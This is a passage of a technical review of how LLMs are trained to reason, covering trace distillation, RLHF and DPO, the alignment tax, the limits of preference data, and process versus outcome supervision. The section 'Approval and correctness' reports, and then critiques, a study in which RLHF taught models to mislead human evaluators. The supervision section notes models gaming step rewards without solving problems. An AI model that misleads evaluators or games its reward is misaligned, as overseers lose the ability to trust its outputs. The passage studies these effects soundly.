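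A thousand examples may not be enough, because more data still helps. The 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, from the same Qwen2.5 family as *s1* and *LIMO*, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 samples, about 15 points above both. A small data set can also still require a lot of training. Yu and colleagues cite work showing that models need several passes over reasoning traces, and that stopping too soon can greatly reduce accuracy. Benchmark problems may also have leaked into Qwen2.5's pretraining data, which could make small data sets look more effective than they are.

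### Structure and content

Li and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter by damaging 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways and fine-tuning a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

To change only the content, the researchers replaced digits with random ones, which could turn 1 + 1 = 2 into 1 + 1 = 3, deleted sentences with phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again", or used traces that ended in a wrong answer. To change the structure, they had a second model split each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or swapped some for steps from solutions to other problems. They left the written solution at the end of each trace unchanged. The average below covers AIME 2024 and three other mathematics tests.

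| Training data | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Original correct traces | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| All sentences with "wait" and similar phrases deleted | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3% | 33.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
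| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 13.3% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% | 10.0% |

Training on traces with mostly random digits still gave more than half of the usual gain in accuracy, while training on traces with all their steps shuffled gave none. Each shuffled step still made sense on its own but no longer followed from the one before, and the model learned to write this way. Its responses were long and full of phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and over 92% of them opened with such a phrase, before there was anything to reconsider.

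With the steps deleted, the model learned only from the final write-up and did worse than with no fine-tuning, even though the write-up was correct and explained each step. According to Li and colleagues, a model also needs to see how a trace deals with mistakes and dead ends.

The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, which is that structure matters and content doesn't. Shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as randomising 70% of the digits, so models can tolerate moderate damage of either kind. When every digit was random, the model solved almost no problems, a worse result than any change to the structure produced. The two kinds of damage are also hard to compare, because one is measured as a share of digits and the other as a share of steps. The student was a strong model that could already do arithmetic, so it could probably treat wrong sums as noise.

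### Errors and familiar wording

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied errors in much smaller models. They compared human-written solutions to the MATH and GSM8K training problems with solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model from the same family as some of the smaller ones. They split the larger model's solutions by whether the final answer was correct.

Two student models scored higher on GSM8K after training on machine-written solutions with wrong answers than after training on correct human solutions. Gemma-2-2B scored 29% with human solutions, 40% with machine-written solutions that had wrong answers and 38% with machine-written solutions that had correct ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 39%, 59% and 58%. The gap between human and machine-written solutions is large, but small differences mean little because each training set had only 594 examples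 and the researchers reported the highest test score in each run.

Chandra and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that solutions with wrong answers are often mostly right. In a sample of ten such solutions by the larger Gemma model, six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. One flawed solution counted the ways a student can choose four courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counted some choices more than once and missed others, but the errors cancelled and gave the correct total of 9. Filtering by answer is therefore a rather poor way to separate good reasoning from bad, which may be why it made no significant difference in *OpenThoughts*.

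The other explanation is that text by a similar model is easier to learn from because the student already assigns it a high probability. A low loss at the start of training is a rough sign of this. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of familiar text, the researchers had the larger model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on a mix of these and solutions with correct answers.

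| Training data | MATH-500 | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model's solutions, correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model's solutions, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| Correct answers, with 25% deeply flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| Correct answers, with 50% deeply flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| All deeply flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

The deeply flawed solutions were about as familiar to the student as the good ones, but after training on them alone it scored 8%, below the base model's 12% with no training and no examples in the prompt. Familiar text therefore can't make up for bad reasoning. Correct answers also mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to hit a target. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

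The researchers also had the larger model reword the human solutions without changing the mathematics. The MATH-500 score rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. This is the best evidence that wording itself matters. But the rewording made the text only slightly more probable under the base model (perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 4.00 to 3.87), so something else, such as a clearer layout, may explain part of the gain.

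The kind of error seems to matter more than the number of errors. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that models can tolerate many isolated errors in their training data but are harmed by even a few that spoil all the later steps. That would explain why Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could learn from traces with mostly random digits while Gemma-2-2B got worse from traces with invented lemmas, although the difference in model size probably mattered too.

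### How long a trace should be

Long traces can be much better training data than short ones. Li and colleagues compared training on their 4,618 long traces with training on the short solutions in NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems. The long traces raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's AIME score from 16.7% to 40.0%, and its responses to AIME problems grew from about 800 tokens to nearly 16,000. The short solutions lowered its AIME score to 13.3% and its MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. The two sets also differed in who wrote them and in whether they included checking and backtracking, so length may not be the cause. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism of research on length in general.

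Longer chains of thought don't always help. Yu and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls. The best length is greater for harder problems and smaller for more capable models. A simple calculation suggests why accuracy eventually falls. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish a 20-step solution without error 82% of the time, but a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. But using fewer steps means doing more in each one, which makes each step more likely to go wrong. A more capable model can do more in each step, so it needs fewer of them.

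The same curve appears in the traces that trained models write. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted many attempts at each AIME 2024 problem by length, for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. For each model, accuracy first rose with length and then fell, and correct traces were on average shorter than incorrect ones. Differences in difficulty can't explain the result, because the attempts compared were at the same problem. But a model that has gone wrong may keep writing for longer, so shortening its traces wouldn't necessarily make them correct.

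### Weak students and strong teachers

If the best trace length depends on the student, long traces from a very strong teacher may be poor training data for a small model. Several studies in the survey by Yu and colleagues support this. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters didn't reliably benefit from long traces or from larger teachers, and often did better with shorter, simpler traces. Mixing short traces with long ones helped. Another team trained a medium-sized model on the long traces, then had it write the training data for the small one.

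A teacher model's reasoning style matters as well as its strength. Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which students learned more from teachers that reasoned directly towards an answer than from teachers that explored many alternatives, even when the exploratory teachers were stronger models. This may be why QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 in *OpenThoughts*, though that project didn't establish the reason.

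But small models can learn a lot from long traces if they get enough of them. Llama-3.1-8B gained very little from the 17,000 traces in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Guo and colleagues used about 800,000 samples, and their Llama student of the same size reached 50.4% on AIME 2024. Even their student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9%, although it was a Qwen model. The two data sets differed in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more traces, but it suggests that weak students can learn this kind of reasoning. They may need far more examples because they have to learn the methods from the traces, while a strong model has already seen those methods in earlier training.

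### Does fine-tuning teach form or skills?

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from fine-tuning on chain-of-thought data. One view is that the model learns the form of reasoning, such as writing at length, checking its work and trying another approach, but draws on skills it gained in pretraining. *LIMA* made a similar claim about instruction tuning. Another view is that fine-tuning teaches the model skills that it can combine in new ways. For example, a model that has practised calculating discounts in some problems and adding tax in others could solve a problem that requires both.

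The strongest support for the first reading comes from small and damaged data sets. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning, though those examples can hardly have taught it any mathematics. The results with random digits also support this reading, as does the finding that one long attempt after fine-tuning was as effective as several short attempts before it.

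To support the second reading, Yu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained on chains of thought could combine simple skills they had learned to solve unseen or more complex problems. The older experiments with addition are a simple case of this. The models of Nye and colleagues solved some nine-digit sums by repeating the step they had learned for each column more times than in any training example. Zelikman and colleagues saw the same with nine- and ten-digit sums. Models that had learned only what a solution looks like could not have done this. Gemma-2-2B also got worse when it learned from invented formulas, which would have done little harm if only the form of the reasoning mattered.

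The disagreement arises partly because the experiments differ. The evidence that models learn form comes mostly from strong models, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already do most of the mathematics and were trained on fairly small data sets of at most 17,000 traces. The evidence that models learn skills comes largely from models that could barely do the task beforehand. GPT-J, for example, solved under 1% of two-digit sums before training, so the traces had little existing skill to bring out. Both readings are probably right for the cases they draw on. The large distillation data sets are used to train both weak and strong models, so they are likely to teach some form and some skills.

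Form and skill also overlap. Knowing when to abandon an approach is a habit of writing, but it is also a skill because it lets a model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Models seem to learn it only if the traces contain examples of it. Yu and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained only on the shortest correct path to each solution didn't learn to backtrack, because those paths contained no wrong steps.

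## How does RLHF affect multi-step reasoning?

Supervised fine-tuning needs people to write good responses. People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better, and RLHF trains the model on these judgements. RLHF made language models much better at giving people what they asked for, but its effects on multi-step reasoning have been mixed. Models lost accuracy on some standard tests after RLHF, and training on people's preferences can make a model less likely to check its work, even when checking leads to more correct answers.

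### The three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the pattern for later work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses.
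2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model responded to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each response. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then made high-scoring responses more likely.

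Contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT to a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the last result partly to what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering, which are common in sets like FLAN, made up only about 18%. Mathematics had no category of its own, so the preferences probably contained little information about how to solve a long problem.

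### Learning a reward from comparisons

A ranking doesn't give any response a score, so the reward model has to infer one. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

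Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, people should choose each half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, people should choose that response 73% of the time, or 88% if the difference is 2.

The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If it scores the preferred response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, so training corrects the reward model more strongly. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every reward would not change them.

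Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of the contractors' rankings and used them to predict the other contractors' choices. The models were right 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward model could hardly have done much better.

### The KL penalty and DPO

The reinforcement learning stage raises the expected reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from the first stage:

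$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may settle on a few high-scoring responses and lose its variety. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated models poorly when they were trained with β at 0 or 2, and that the best value was between 0.01 and 0.02.

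This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and one has a reward 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, the better response becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so its share rises from 50% to 88%. With β at 2, it rises only to 62%.

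Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to remove both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses what remains as a score s(y) for each response and puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other:

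$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and makes larger corrections for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. The model doesn't have to generate any text during training. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. But DPO learns from the same comparisons as the original method, so it can't use information that they leave out.

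### The alignment tax

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and RTE tests natural language inference. DROP comes closest to testing multi-step reasoning because many of its questions require counting or arithmetic with numbers from a passage. The prompts are zero-shot except in the row marked few-shot.

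| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Not all scores fell, and the RTE score rose by 14 points. On DROP, the cause of the loss seems to depend on whether the prompt includes examples. Without examples, most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. When the prompt included them, supervised fine-tuning didn't lower the score, but reinforcement learning lowered it by 8 points. DROP scores measure how closely the words of an answer match a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences will score lower even when it is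 right. Examples in the prompt can correct that habit, so the few-shot row is better evidence of damage to reasoning.

The last column shows the remedy Ouyang and colleagues chose. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text. This recovered most of the loss on SQuAD v2, translation and few-shot DROP, and the contractors liked the responses about as much as before. A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the default failed to restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

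*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers compared the model just before and after RLHF, so their results exclude any harm from instruction tuning. In their main experiments, the model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward, then repeated the process. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell.

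They tried many remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small number of added weights, and distilling from the model as it was before RLHF. These reduced the tax but also reduced the reward. The best compromise was generally to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

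Reading comprehension was the only area where adding pretraining data, as OpenAI had done, worked better than averaging. Lin and colleagues point out that even four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data was only about 0.03% of what the model had originally seen, so it may have included almost no examples of some abilities. Averaging the early, middle and late layers in different proportions helped a little more. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%.

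These results are fairly weak evidence about multi-step reasoning, because neither team measured the loss in performance on mathematics problems or written chains of thought. They do suggest that RLHF can make a model worse at tasks the preferences don't cover, and that developers can undo much of the harm.

### Approval and correctness

A response can also win approval without being correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised the share of responses they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the experiment, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong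 responses.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the story experiments. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model's input included none of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded convincing.

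A repeat of one of the two story experiments used full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and chain-of-thought prompting. During RLHF, accuracy rose from 49%, about chance for a choice between two answers, to 72%. When the stories were shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance. The repeat didn't include the human evaluation, and the programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of its prompts cut short. The original result is therefore weak evidence of how often RLHF makes models more persuasive than correct. This probably happens mainly when the reward can't distinguish a right answer from a plausible one. The repeat also suggests that a reward learned from human preferences can improve accuracy if the model and the reward model have the information they need.

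### When the better strategy loses the vote

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) argues that preference data would cause problems for reasoning even if annotators never made mistakes, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much.

One analysis treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, such as replying directly or backtracking (going back over earlier steps to check or replace them). Post-training changes which strategy the model uses for which question. This resembles an election in which the questions are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Earlier research found that RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last, and the candidate with the most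 points wins. A candidate that serves all voters well but is rarely anyone's favourite can lose to one that many voters like only slightly more.

Suppose a model can answer a problem directly or with backtracking. Annotators prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and if both answers are correct, they prefer the direct one because it is shorter.

| Number of problems | Direct answer | Answer with backtracking | Annotators prefer |
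|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Correct | Correct | Direct |
| 3 | Wrong | Correct | Backtracking |

Backtracking is right on all ten problems but loses the vote by 7 to 3. A Bradley-Terry reward model whose only input is the strategy a response uses will therefore score direct answers higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the model starts by using each strategy half the time and β is 0.5, the formula for the best model makes direct answers e^(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4, times as likely as backtracking. It then answers directly about 84% of the time, and its accuracy falls from 85% to about 75%.

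If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, backtracking earns 1.0 on average and direct answers earn 0.7. With the same β, the model backtracks about 65% of the time, and its accuracy rises to about 89%. The two rewards shift the model in opposite directions, though the sizes of the shifts aren't comparable because the rewards are on different scales.

A real reward model reads the whole response and may detect some wrong answers, but this might not be enough. Suppose it ranks all ten pairs correctly and always scores the preferred response one point higher. If the language model can't predict which problems need checking, answering directly still gets a higher total reward than backtracking, because it scores one point higher on seven problems and one point lower on three. Backtracking gets the higher total only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 7/3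 times the penalty for unnecessary checking, and even error-free comparisons contain no information about that ratio.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result. Let u(q, M(q)) be the value of model M's response to question q, and let |S| be the number of strategies in the pretrained model. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some objective for which

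$$\frac{\max_{M^*}\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[u(q, M^*(q))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_q\big[u(q, M(q))\big]} \;\ge\; \Omega\big(\sqrt{|S|}\big)$$

Here M is the model the algorithm produces, and M* is the best model post-training could have produced. Ω means that the ratio grows at least as fast as the square root, up to a constant factor. With 100 times as many strategies, the lower bound on the ratio is ten times as large.

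The theorem holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power and unlimited, error-free comparisons, including ones it requests during training. It also holds even if every value lies between 0 and 1 and the values of all strategies for a question add up to 1. But it assumes that possible questions greatly outnumber the model's strategies and internal representations, so the model can't learn the best strategy for each question separately. It also assumes that post-training redirects existing strategies without adding new ones, which researchers dispute.

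The proof divides the questions into groups that favour different strategies but look much the same to the model. In one group, the favoured strategy could have a high value and the others almost none, while in another, all strategies could have nearly the same value. The rankings don't show in which group the choice of strategy matters more, so whatever the algorithm chooses, some set of values fits the rankings and makes that choice a poor one.

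The theorem describes a worst case, so it proves that some objective causes trouble, but not that solving mathematics problems does. Disagreement between annotators can also supply some of the missing information. If 99% of people choose one response, the difference in value is probably larger than if 55% do, and earlier studies found that comparisons can be enough when these percentages follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Zhao and colleagues doubt that annotators' errors on reasoning problems are so regular. They also show that if the chance of choosing a response is proportional to its value, rather than to the exponential of its value, the gap can grow in proportion to |S| itself.

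### Do annotators dislike backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether preferences favour answers without backtracking in practice. They took 50 questions from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a set of tests that includes logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question ten times. The researchers discarded the wrong answers, then paired a correct answer that contained backtracking with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the annotator, following either instructions modelled on InstructGPT's or a brief request to pick the better response. The table shows how often it chose the answer without backtracking.

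| Pair | MATH, full instructions | MATH, brief request | LiveBench, full instructions | LiveBench, brief request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct answer and longest with backtracking | 78% | 94% | 52% | 70% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | 72% | 78% | 56% | 70% |

The annotator preferred direct answers in every version, and the preference remained when the researchers compared the shortest answers of each kind, so it wasn't only a dislike of very long responses. But the results for LiveBench with full instructions were close. In the first comparison there, the annotator chose backtracking 41% of the time and the direct answer 52%, a small difference for at most 50 pairs. The annotator was a language model, and people might choose differently.

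The preference is reasonable for any one pair, since a reader gains nothing from extra checking if the answer is correct anyway. Zhao and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's responses to ten questions and found that the great majority of its backtracking corrected no error. But it's hard to predict which checks will be needed, so a habit of checking can improve accuracy overall even if it looks unnecessary in most individual responses.

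Zhao and colleagues also tested how well models recover from damage to their reasoning by inserting the word "not" into their responses every 100 tokens during generation. On 25 questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 40% to 28%, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces stayed at 56%. The second model had learned much more than backtracking from those traces, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. Still, the result fits the idea that checking makes reasoning more robust.

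### Adding what comparisons leave out

Annotators can supply some of the missing information directly by giving numerical scores, which could show how strong a preference is or mark especially bad responses. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a number of scores proportional to log²|S| is enough to keep the gap below a constant, however many strategies there are. In the ten-problem example, annotators might take off ten points for a wrong answer and one for unnecessary checking. Direct answers would then lose 30 points and backtracking only 7. The scores still have to reflect what matters, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design them in practice.

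A simpler option is to tell annotators to declare a tie unless one response is clearly better. The seven problems that both strategies solve would then count as ties, and backtracking would win the other three. This works when success is close to all or nothing, but it discards the finer judgements that make preferences useful for writing. Developers can also tell annotators to reward backtracking, if they already know that it helps. For R1, DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, so that it interfered less with the reasoning before it.

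Training on comparisons can also work well for mathematics if correctness decides which response wins. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) sampled many solutions to each training problem, paired correct ones with wrong ones and trained on the pairs with a variant of DPO. After several rounds, the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) compared DPO on such pairs with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. The two performed similarly on mathematics when the DPO pairs were regularly refreshed with new solutions from the model being trained, and both did much better than DPO on a fixed set of solutions.

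These methods keep the format of preference data but label it by checking answers against a key instead of asking annotators which response they prefer. Zhao and colleagues note that many preference methods for reasoning depend on this kind of check. It is easy to set up for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but not for planning a trip or writing a research report, where people still have to judge the result.

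## Should feedback judge the answer or each step?

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Checking the final answer takes few resources and is hard to game, but it doesn't show where a solution went wrong or whether a right answer came from sound reasoning. Step feedback has produced models that judge reasoning better, but when researchers used it as a reward, the models being trained often found ways to score well without solving the problem.

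### One verdict for five steps

Suppose a customer buys four boxes of six pens at $2 a pen, gets 25% off and pays with a $50 note. The discount is $12, so the change is $14. Here are two attempts at the problem:

| Step | One error | Two errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of pens | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2. Full price | 24 × 2 = 48 | 24 × 2 = 48 |
| 3. Discount | 25% of 48 = 14 (wrong) | 25% of 48 = 14 (wrong) |
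| 4. Price paid | 48 − 14 = 34 | 48 − 14 = 36 (wrong) |
| 5. Change | 50 − 34 = 16 | 50 − 36 = 14 |
| Outcome supervision | 0 | 1 |
| Process supervision | Steps 1 and 2 right, step 3 wrong | Steps 1 and 2 right, step 3 wrong |

Under outcome supervision, the attempt with one error fails, and reinforcement learning typically makes all five of its steps less likely, including the two correct ones at the start. The attempt with two errors passes, so training makes both mistakes more likely. Researchers call the difficulty of identifying which steps contributed to a final reward the credit-assignment problem. Averaging over many attempts helps because correct steps appear in successful attempts more often than mistakes do, but longer solutions require more attempts.

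He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, measured how often judging a step by the final answer gets it wrong. They took 30,000 steps from mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B and had the model finish each solution 128 times from just before the step and 128 times from just after it. The chance of success fell after 32.6% of steps in correct solutions and rose after 30.2% of steps in failed ones. Some of these cases must be noise, because a success rate estimated from 128 attempts can be off by several percentage points and the average step changed it by only two or three. Even so, rewarding only the answer probably makes many harmful steps more likely and many helpful ones less likely.

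### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They measured final-answer error (the share of problems with a wrong answer) and trace error (the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found a wrong step in the solution).

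Their most outcome-based method was from *STaR*, where a model learns from its own solutions that reach the right answer. Their most process-based method was fine-tuning on human-written solutions. They also trained two kinds of reward model to help choose among 96 sampled solutions. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right. A process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are right, and they trained theirs on human labels for 1,560 solutions.

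| Training data | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Model's own solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two training methods led to similar final-answer errors, but the model that learned from its own solutions made many more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found 6 a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still arrived at 12. The trace error rates are approximate because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate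 is an average, and it would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake or 31.7% if one was enough.

The kind of reward model made little difference to trace error. Uesato and colleagues used both kinds for reinforcement learning, starting from the model fine-tuned on human solutions. Trace error was 3.4% with the outcome reward model and 3.8% with the process reward model. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. This may be because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. The researchers warn that the result may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where bad steps can lead to a good result more often.

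### 800,000 step labels

OpenAI collected far more step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sampled solutions to MATH problems from a model based on GPT-4 and had people label each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions were chosen because they had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model, so each contained a mistake that the reward model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The researchers moved 4,500 MATH test problems into the training data and kept the other 500 for testing, which later papers use as the MATH-500 set.

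A process reward model gives each step i a probability rᵢ of being right. With labels yᵢ of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and K steps, its usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to score a whole solution. If the first three steps of the pen problem get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05, the solution scores below 0.05 whatever the later steps get.

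Picking the solution that the process reward model scored highest, out of many samples, solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems. This did much better than using an outcome reward model or a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, more controlled test. They used their best process reward model in place of human annotators to label one set of solutions both by step and by outcome. Small reward models trained on the step labels beat those trained on the outcome labels at every data set size. The same trend may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference. A few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels, and a difference appears only when there are many step labels.

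Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among sampled solutions. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote those solutions, and left that for later work. Their result is therefore strong evidence that step labels produce a reward model that is better at evaluating mathematics solutions, but it doesn't show that rewarding each step teaches a model to reason better.

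### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an estimate of how likely each step is to lead to the right answer. A second model finishes the solution several times from the end of each step (eight times in the main experiments), and a program checks the answers. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed. A "hard" label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the pen problem, six of eight continuations might reach $14 after step 2, giving a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. If none reaches $14 after the wrong discount in step 3, both labels for that step are 0.

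The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. To check the method, they also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, because more wrong steps led to a right answer at least once.

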